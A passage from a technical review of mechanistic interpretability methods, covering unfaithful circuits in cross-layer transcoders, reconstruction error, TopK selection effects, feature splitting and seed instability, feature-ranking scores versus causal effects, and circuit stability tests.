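### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate the problem with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs:

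$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and if they match, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. One neuron in the second layer then computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network can't produce the answer without this second step.

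A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, none of its second-layer features fired, and eight first-layer features produced both outputs. Four of them each fired on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four fired when a pair matched. A graph of this transcoder would show a one-step lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did use the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, because their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

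The training objective favors features that skip intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on a feature's activation multiplied by the norm of all its decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes to nine layers with a decoder of norm 1 for each, the joined norm is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. Nine separate features, one per layer, would have norms adding up to 9. Some transcoders instead use a TopK rule, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features and adds no penalty for extra decoders. A first-layer feature that is already active can therefore replace features in later layers with little or no added penalty, and nothing in the objective favors keeping the intermediate step.

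The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread about evenly across all layers with per-layer transcoders.

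The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely among the layers. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 features each. Layer 3 received 13.8, although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Early features still seemed to perform some of the later layers' computation, but that computation was not concentrated in the first layer.

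The choice of transcoder can change the conclusion. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software licence with "sell". The graph built with per-layer transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combined with features for forms of "sell". In the graph built with cross-layer transcoders, the prediction came mostly from simple features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorised the text. Inhibiting the general verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. This favours the per-layer account, though Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown. The two sets of transcoders also came from different research groups, so their decoders may not be the only relevant difference.

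*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) adds preliminary evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less closely it matched any individual neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original layer does not use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. The transcoders normally learned the layer's own method, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of a single point, whose first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0. Although the layer treats this point like any other, the transcoder learned a feature for it alone, because one memorised feature is sparser than three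 general ones.

This error is visible in the derivatives. In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input, but at the memorised point the transcoder's first three outputs each depend on all three inputs. Penalising the mismatch between the two sets of derivatives during training removed the memorised feature, though Olah presents this result as informal and tentative. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the same kind of mismatch in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. At one layer, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's matrix of derivatives and the MLP's was only about 0.3.

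A user can look for skipped steps by counting the active features in each layer. A step may have been skipped if a layer has many active neurons but almost no active features, or if the cross-layer and per-layer graphs differ greatly. A more decisive test is to block an earlier layer's output from reaching a later layer in the original model, leaving other routes intact. In the hand-built network, this makes the answer wrong, which shows that the second layer depends on the first layer's result. It would do little harm if the two layers were computing the same thing in parallel.

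### A check against the greater-than circuit

For a few behaviours in real models, earlier research describes a mechanism to compare results with. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* studied the same circuit with per-layer transcoders. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to recover it with a cross-layer transcoder.

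Their transcoder had 589,824 features. They selected the most influential ones from a graph of the 1711 prompt, then measured which completions each feature promoted for about 100 different starting years. Several features fired before large numbers in ordinary text and promoted late years, as expected.

Other features did not match the known neurons. The feature with the strongest link to "18" mainly promoted years above 60, so it would support 62 even after 1790, whereas the known neurons adjust to the starting year. Some features did depend on the starting year but covered a very narrow range. One contributed only for starting years from 06 to 14, and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature promoted early years, which is the wrong direction for the task. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and another promoted multiples of five.

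Many narrow features could together produce greater-than behaviour, but they would work more like a lookup table than like the mechanism found in the neurons. The comparison doesn't settle whether the transcoder is at fault. Goodfire selected features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to that prompt's starting year, while the 2023 study combined many prompts. The analysis also measured only each feature's direct effect on the logits, not its effects through later features. Selecting features over all the starting years would be a fairer test.

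### Reconstruction error

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written with scrambled letters, for malware that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to be least accurate on unusual text, which is often what a safety auditor most wants to explain.

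This failure is easier to notice than a skipped step, because the error nodes appear in the graph and lower its replacement and completeness scores. But a higher score does not always mean better reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues compared several cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B on the same 100 prompts:

| Version | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
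|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, same number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but a higher replacement score than the first TopK version. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that bypass the error nodes. Scores are therefore most informative for comparing transcoders with similar numbers of active features.

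Removing the errors shows how much a behaviour depends on them. In the earlier experiments on subject-verb agreement, removing the SAE errors in the residual stream severely damaged the circuits. An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B hints at what these errors contain. For sentences with a relative clause, researchers replaced the errors at the last word with their average values in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, but restoring the 25 most important features around layers 18 and 19 to their usual values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

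Much of the missing information therefore seems to pass through features that later SAEs capture. The errors may hold intermediate results, or features that the earlier SAEs failed to learn. The restoration doesn't show which, and it doesn't rule out other routes through the errors.

### Changes in which features are active

An attribution graph's predictions can be wrong even when its features are accurate, if an intervention changes which features are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this in TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. Most of the comparisons use SAEs that have 32,768 features and keep the 16 highest-scoring ones at each position.

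A feature just below the cut-off has an activation of zero. If its score rises slightly, it enters the selection and its activation jumps to about the cut-off value, while another feature's activation drops to zero. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it doesn't include either change.

Li set one feature at a time to zero and recomputed the active features in the next layer. The set of active features changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. In those cases, features entering or leaving the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. Reducing a feature's activation by 10%, rather than to zero, changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

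Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the top 16 again. On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

The margin graph predicted activations more accurately than the standard graph but was worse at predicting the model's output. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model on subject-verb agreement prompts and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

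For example, suppose an SAE has two features, pointing along the two axes of a two-dimensional activation, and keeps only the feature with the larger value. If the activation is (1.0, 0.9), the SAE selects the first feature and leaves an error of (0, 0.9). An intervention then lowers the activation to (0.8, 0.9), so the SAE switches to the second feature.

| | Features' contribution | Error term | Total |
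|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | (1.0, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| True result | (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Standard graph, old error term | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Margin graph, old error term | (0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | (0, 1.8) |

The margin graph predicts both features correctly but gets the total badly wrong because it holds the error term fixed when that term should have changed too, while the standard graph gets only the total right. In Li's TopK SAEs, the features that entered or left the active set typically accounted for a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activation. In the model, a change in the reconstruction error cancels this excess, but the output test held that error at its old value.

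The margin graph is better for finding which features an intervention switches on or off, but its predicted activations are a poor basis for predicting what the model does next. Errors also build up when a prediction passes through several SAEs. Over two layers, converting the change to features halfway gave errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Keeping the prediction in the residual stream until the end reduced the error to 0.053.

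These results may not apply to every attribution graph. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 for an SAE with an ordinary ReLU, because ReLU activations rise smoothly from zero. Li did not test JumpReLU transcoders, which also have thresholds at which activations jump. The margin graph's advantage disappeared when Li removed all 16 active features at once from the Pythia-70M pair.

Users can check for this problem by measuring how far the important features are from the cut-off. For a modest number of interventions, rerunning the model and applying the SAE again is simpler. On a data-centre GPU, 48 exact reruns of the relevant layer took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

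### Splitting and absorption

Learned features may also be too narrow. *Splitting* occurs when a transcoder learns many specific features instead of a single general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They also found that features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

In *absorption*, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York because New York has its own feature. Training for sparsity encourages this because activating only the specific feature uses fewer features than activating both.

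Both problems can make an attribution method miss an important concept. Suppose twelve features promote "during", each on a different prompt, and each has an effect of 0.6 on its own prompt. Averaged over all twelve prompts, each feature's effect is only 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would discard all twelve, even though the concept contributes 0.6 on every prompt.

A user can test for gaps in a feature's coverage by checking whether it fires on new examples of the concept in its label. Grouping similar features into supernodes recovers some of the lost generality, but different members may be active on different prompts, which makes the groups hard to reuse. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, report no splitting or absorption in their own transcoders under standard training.

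### Features that differ between training runs

A feature may also depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds learned mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of the first.

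| Features in each transcoder | Shared features | Share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

When the transcoder was made about thirty times as large, the number of shared features only slightly more than doubled. In all but the largest transcoder, most of the shared features closely matched a single neuron. Many of the unshared features had stayed close to their random starting weights, which helps explain why another seed produced different features. This was true of TopK transcoders, but in a JumpReLU transcoder most of the active features moved far from their starting weights.

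One-to-one matching may exaggerate how much SAEs disagree, because a feature in one SAE can be a combination of several features in another. Li trained SAEs from six seeds and tried to rebuild one seed's attribution graph from another's. Pairing individual features recovered 22% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, while combining a few features at a time recovered 57%.

Selecting only active features causes some of the remaining disagreement. Li recovered 85% of the part of the graph that involves active features by combining all of the other SAE's features, but only 47% by combining just its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of that loss. Two graphs can therefore look different because the same information falls just above the cut-off in one SAE and just below it in the other.

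Training a second transcoder and checking whether the important features and paths reappear directly tests whether they are stable. This takes a lot of compute for a cross-layer transcoder, and a graph from a single training run does not show whether its features are unstable.

### Which errors would tests in the original model catch?

Ameisen and colleagues treat each attribution graph as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by changing features in the original model. This is a reasonable reply to these criticisms, but how well it works depends on the kind of error.

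Selection changes are the easiest to detect, because rerunning the model shows which features switch on or off. Testing a feature on new prompts can expose a memorised example or a label that is too broad. Interventions are less informative about reconstruction error, because patching an error node measures how much the output depends on it but not what information it carries.

A graph that skips steps can still pass the usual tests. In the hand-built network, changing one of the lookup features and its contributions to both layers would change the answer just as the graph predicts. To reveal the skipped step, a test has to involve something missing from the graph, such as the connection between the two layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that they usually change whole groups of features, try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm a rough account of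 the mechanism without confirming each step.

Feature splitting can make a correct hypothesis look wrong. Inhibiting one narrow feature may barely change the output because similar features remain active. Inhibiting all of them together would reveal the effect, but only if the researcher has found them.

Tests in the original model are least useful for resolving differences between transcoders trained with different seeds. Two such transcoders could give different graphs of the same prompt, and the interventions suggested by each could work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about the Dallas example. Measuring effects in the original model makes the results less dependent on the transcoder, but researchers are still changing the transcoder's features.

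## Choosing features by activation, probe weight or Shapley value

Gradient methods and attribution graphs estimate what would happen if a feature changed. Researchers often use simpler scores to choose learned features. These scores describe when a feature is active or how much a probe relies on it, and they need only saved activations and a label for each text, such as whether the model answered correctly. However, they don't measure a feature's causal effect, which is what matters when researchers use the chosen features for steering or ablation.

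### The common rankings

In this table, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on text $x$, $v_i$ is its direction, and $w$ is the weight vector of a linear probe trained to detect the behaviour.

| Ranking | Score for feature $i$ |
|---|---|
| Activation | Average of $f_i(x)$ over the texts |
| Mean difference | Average on texts with the behaviour minus the average on texts without it |
| Frequency difference | The same, using how often the feature is active |
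| Correlation | Correlation between $f_i(x)$ and the label |
| Mutual information | How much knowing $f_i(x)$ reduces uncertainty about the label |
| Probe weight | $w \cdot v_i$, the feature's alignment with the probe |
| Shapley value | The feature's average contribution to the probe's output |

The statistical rankings find useful features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) used several of them to choose features for steering. In sentiment steering with Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 38% without steering to 60% with features chosen by mean difference and 66% with those chosen by mutual information.

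The order within a ranking is less reliable. Success did not keep improving as Liu and colleagues added features, from the top 100 to the top 1,500. On Gemma 2 2B, they also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next hundred, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of these sets worked better than the top 100, although a few would probably have done so by luck. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to feature splitting, since two features for nearly the same concept can have very different scores if one fires more strongly. Adding features that point in similar directions to the top-ranked ones helped, but most of the gains were under two percentage points.

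Probe weights can also depend on arbitrary training choices. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to detect true statements, varying only the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was always at least 98%, but the most heavily penalised probe shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. When several features are active together, a probe can be equally accurate with its weight on any of them.

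### Why activations do not determine effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that statistics of observed activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, even if the dataset is larger or more carefully analysed.

Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on every prompt, and a feature points along $x_1$. Model A outputs $x_2$, while model B outputs $x_1$.

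| Activation | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), observed | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2), observed | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 3), observed | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 2), after adding 1 to the first coordinate of (2, 2) | 2 | 3 |

The two models give the same output on every observed activation, so any correlation, probe weight or Shapley value computed from these data is the same for both. But steering along the feature changes the output by 0 in model A and by 1 in model B. A probe that reads the first coordinate has a slope of 1, which matches the steering effect in B but not in A. The model $x_2 + t(x_1 - x_2)$ also fits the data for any value of $t$, and steering changes its output by $t$, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

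The general proof works in the same way. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, let $x_0$ be one of those activations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to $V$. If $F$ is the function from activations to the output, then

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_0)$$

equals $F$ on every observed activation. An intervention that changes the activation by $\bar{u}$ on average has an effect under $F_\zeta$ that differs from its effect under $F$ by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies entirely within $V$, the data leave the effect undetermined.

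With $n$ prompts, $V$ has at most $n - 1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. The activations had 768 dimensions per position in GPT-2 and more in the other models. For the typical feature, more than 99.9% of the steering vector's length lay outside $V$.

The proof has two limits. It allows the network to compute almost any function, and it does not apply if activations vary in every direction. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which shows how the output responds to changes in directions where no prompt moves the activations.

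### Predicted and measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included factual recall, arithmetic and indirect object identification. They selected features with a statistical importance test, set each one to zero, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer.

The table shows how often two predictions of this change had the right sign. One was the gradient estimate from attribution patching. The other came from a linear probe that predicted the log-probability from the feature's direction at the final token.

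| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe did worse than guessing because it predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive at the final token, even if the feature was active earlier in the prompt, and the study counted predictions of no change as wrong. These figures therefore exaggerate how often the probe predicted the wrong direction.

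Probes that averaged over all prompt positions mostly avoided this blind spot. But on the three larger models, their predictions differed in sign from the gradient estimate at least as often as the final-token probe's did. The effects they predicted were also usually several times larger than the gradient estimate.

The differences in size were even greater for small steering steps. When Guo and colleagues chose the features with the largest probe coefficients, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of steering. The gradient was closer to the measured effect in all 380 cases, but it was less reliable for larger steps. For steps equal to a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the statistically selected features, depending on the model. For steps five times that size, the share rose to 65% to 74%.

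A probe can even predict the effect of an intervention better than the gradient does. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts, for an average effect of −0.5. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average change in activation is −1, so the probe correctly predicts −0.5. The gradient at 2 is 1, which predicts a fall of 2 on those prompts and an average effect of −1, twice the true value. The probe is correct here because the intervention only moves the activation from one observed value to another.

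Guo and colleagues used different rankings to choose sets of up to ten features per task, then zeroed each set on held-out prompts. Zeroing the sets chosen by estimated effect changed the output more than zeroing those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and more than zeroing those chosen by mean difference in 24. On Gemma 2 9B, the average change was 2.17 standard deviations for sets chosen by estimated effect and 0.03 for those chosen by probe coefficient. The advantage of estimated effect over their statistical importance test was less certain, because the confidence interval included zero.

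One prompt illustrates the difference. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that the importance test ranked highest raised this probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 while changing the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, so it is not further evidence.

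### Combining activation with sensitivity

A feature's contribution depends on both how active it is and how strongly the output responds to it, so a ranking that uses only one can fail badly. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ranking by activation with ranking by activation times gradient, which is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. They tested each ranking on short-passage questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, removing the top-ranked features at every token.

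| Features removed | Still correct, ranked by activation | Still correct, ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |

Removing the lowest-ranked active features did almost no damage under either ranking. Ablating a weakly active feature removes little, so activation was better at ruling features out than at finding the decisive ones.

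Sensitivity alone is no better. In the truth-judgement experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Tiwari and colleagues also compared sets of exactly 16 features. Removing each set flipped the model's answer between true and false at these rates:

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Probe alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| High in both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% |
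| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The gradient ranking used the average size of the gradient without multiplying it by the activation, so a feature that hardly ever fires can rank near the top even though removing it does nothing. Because this ranking didn't test attribution patching, its poor result only seems to contradict the other studies.

The best set of features came from a sparse mask that Tiwari and colleagues trained to find the features that contributed most to the probe's output, taking account of how strongly each one fired. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and removing these 16 features had nearly as large an effect. Only 3 of the 16 were also among the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The probe's direction clearly affected the model's answers in this case, and the mistake was to rank features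 only by their alignment with it.

### Shapley values computed on a probe

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among several contributors. To compute them, we add the features in every possible order, record how much each one changes the output, and average each feature's changes over all the orders.

In the earlier example, either of two features is enough to produce a metric of 2. Whichever feature is added first raises the metric by 2 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1. When both features are needed, the one added last raises the metric by 2, and each again has a Shapley value of 1. Patching the features separately changes the metric by 0 in the first case and −2 in the second. Even exact Shapley values can therefore disagree with activation patching, as conserved relevance scores can.

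Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP, a common way of calculating Shapley values, on SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They compared methods on 116 features that had nonzero weights in the linear probe and were active on at least 5% of validation sentences.

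On the neural probe, the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times change in activation had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. To measure causal effects, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature's activation at the last token and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". The table shows how well the scores predicted the size and direction of this change.

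| Probe and score | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear: probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural: gradient | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agreement between the attribution methods was therefore poor evidence that any of them had found the causally important features in GPT-2.

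However, the attributions explained the probe's output, while the measured effects came from GPT-2's own logits. If the probe relies on a feature that GPT-2's later layers ignore, SHAP should give that feature a high score, but that score counts as an error in this comparison. The results show that explaining a probe is a poor way to explain the model, but they leave open whether integrated gradients would do as badly if applied to the model's own metric.

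The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores may also have hidden useful information. For a linear probe with weight $w_i$ on feature $i$, all three methods give the score

$$\phi_i(x) = w_i\,\big(f_i(x) - b_i\big)$$

where $b_i$ is the feature's average activation over 100 background sentences. They averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences. Since both sets were random samples of the same kind of review, the two average activations should be almost equal, and the sign of the difference is mostly noise. This probably explains why the plain probe weight predicted direction much better. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, though only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one among active features.

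In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences in ways that had a known effect on sentiment. They either deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether the features whose activations had changed had higher scores than randomly chosen features. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks a random one, so 0.5 is chance.

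SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deleted words usually mattered. The suggested explanation is that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature is easy to detect. For insertions, scores averaged over the whole dataset did just as well as scores for the edited sentence, so much of the result may reflect that insertions affect features with high scores in general.

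### Features that detect and features that write

Arad and colleagues offer one reason why activation is a poor guide to effect, which is that many features mainly detect something in the input and do little to the output directly. To measure this, they first multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. Call this list $\ell$. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly, its *input score* is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

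$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they greatly amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary contains $N$ tokens, then

$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \Big(1 - \frac{r}{N}\Big)\,p$$

The full definition subtracts the same quantity without amplification, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.

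In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Those in between scored low on both, perhaps because they act through later features. Even the few features with high scores on both could be awkward to steer with. Amplifying one whose top token was "contact" made the model keep writing "lenses", as if "contact" had just appeared in the text.

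Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that pairs each concept with one learned feature and scores the steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper is relative to lower figures that the benchmark's creators had published for SAEs.

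Each concept has only one feature, so filtering out low-scoring features also removes their concepts. The average over the remaining concepts therefore covers easier cases than the published averages for other methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about 1.07 at both layers. The output score helps avoid features that can't steer, but it doesn't provide better features for the concepts it removes.

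### When a cheap ranking is enough

A ranking that takes little compute works well for proposing candidates that the researcher will then test. *CorrSteer* (2025) describes a method that correlates each feature's activation on generated tokens with task success, steers with the top features, and discards those that do not improve performance. A misleading correlation leads to one unnecessary test, but a useful feature with a low correlation never gets tested. For example, a feature that is equally active on every text has no correlation with success, even if the model cannot do the task without it.

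Activation alone is enough to exclude inactive features from a zero-ablation study, but not from steering or counterfactual patching, which can activate them.

Probe weights and Shapley values suit questions about the probe itself. For example, someone who uses a probe to monitor a model may want to know which features could trigger a false alarm, whether or not the model uses them. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, removing the features best aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings did, but flipped half as many of the model's answers.

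Statistical rankings are also practical when the behaviour has no convenient differentiable metric. For example, a long passage is easy to label as toxic or harmless, but its toxicity is harder to express as a difference between two logits. When such a metric exists and the model's weights are available, statistical rankings save little computation, because one backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of every feature.

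## Testing results against chance, repetition and known circuits

One run of any of these methods gives one set of units and one faithfulness score. The score doesn't show whether other prompts would produce the same set, whether a random set would score as well, or whether the method can find a known circuit.

### Repeating the discovery

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. With EAP, which estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge's importance therefore varies between prompts even when it is measured exactly, and the gradient estimate adds further noise.

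They then ran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. The table shows averages over the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three kinds of change.

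| What changed between runs | Overlap of circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled with replacement | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did. A resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which might reduce the overlap, but this hardly explains why the error for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.66 with resampling and 0.15 with new prompts. The two experiments probably also differed in some other way.

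The selected edges also depended on the method's settings. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two configurations of EAP-IG selected 28 and 10 edges with only 3 in common, though their errors were almost equal (0.19 and 0.20). When Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals for GPT-2 small by adding noise to the embeddings, the selected edges depended on the amount of noise. But the instruction-tuned model's circuits on IOI were tiny and inaccurate, with 3 to 12 edges and errors of at least 0.69. Swapping one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75, so low overlap between such circuits is weak evidence about larger, accurate ones.

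To run the resampling test, known as *bootstrapping*, the researcher draws $N$ prompt pairs with replacement from the original $N$, averages each unit's scores over the draw, and applies the usual selection rule. Repeating this 100 times takes no further runs of the model if the program has saved every unit's score on every prompt. Suppose four draws give the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}. Unit A has a selection rate of 100%, B and C have 75%, and D has 50%. The average overlap between pairs of circuits is 0.58. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, so this circuit falls short even though every draw selected A. The selection rates are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

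In a larger test, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, but just seven appeared in more than 70% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the layer 10 MLP to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the edges that most runs select. This removes edges selected by chance, but it can also remove a real mechanism. If two edges are interchangeable and each run picks one of them, each may appear in only half of the runs, and the rule could discard both. Resampling prompts also can't show how much the learned features depend on an SAE's random seed.

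### Comparing with chance

The simplest control is a random circuit of the same size. Arad and colleagues report that random circuits have a circuit-model distance of 0.69 to 0.75 on the MIB benchmark's IOI task, depending on the model. EAP-IG circuits have a distance of 0.01 to 0.04, which is too low for chance to explain.

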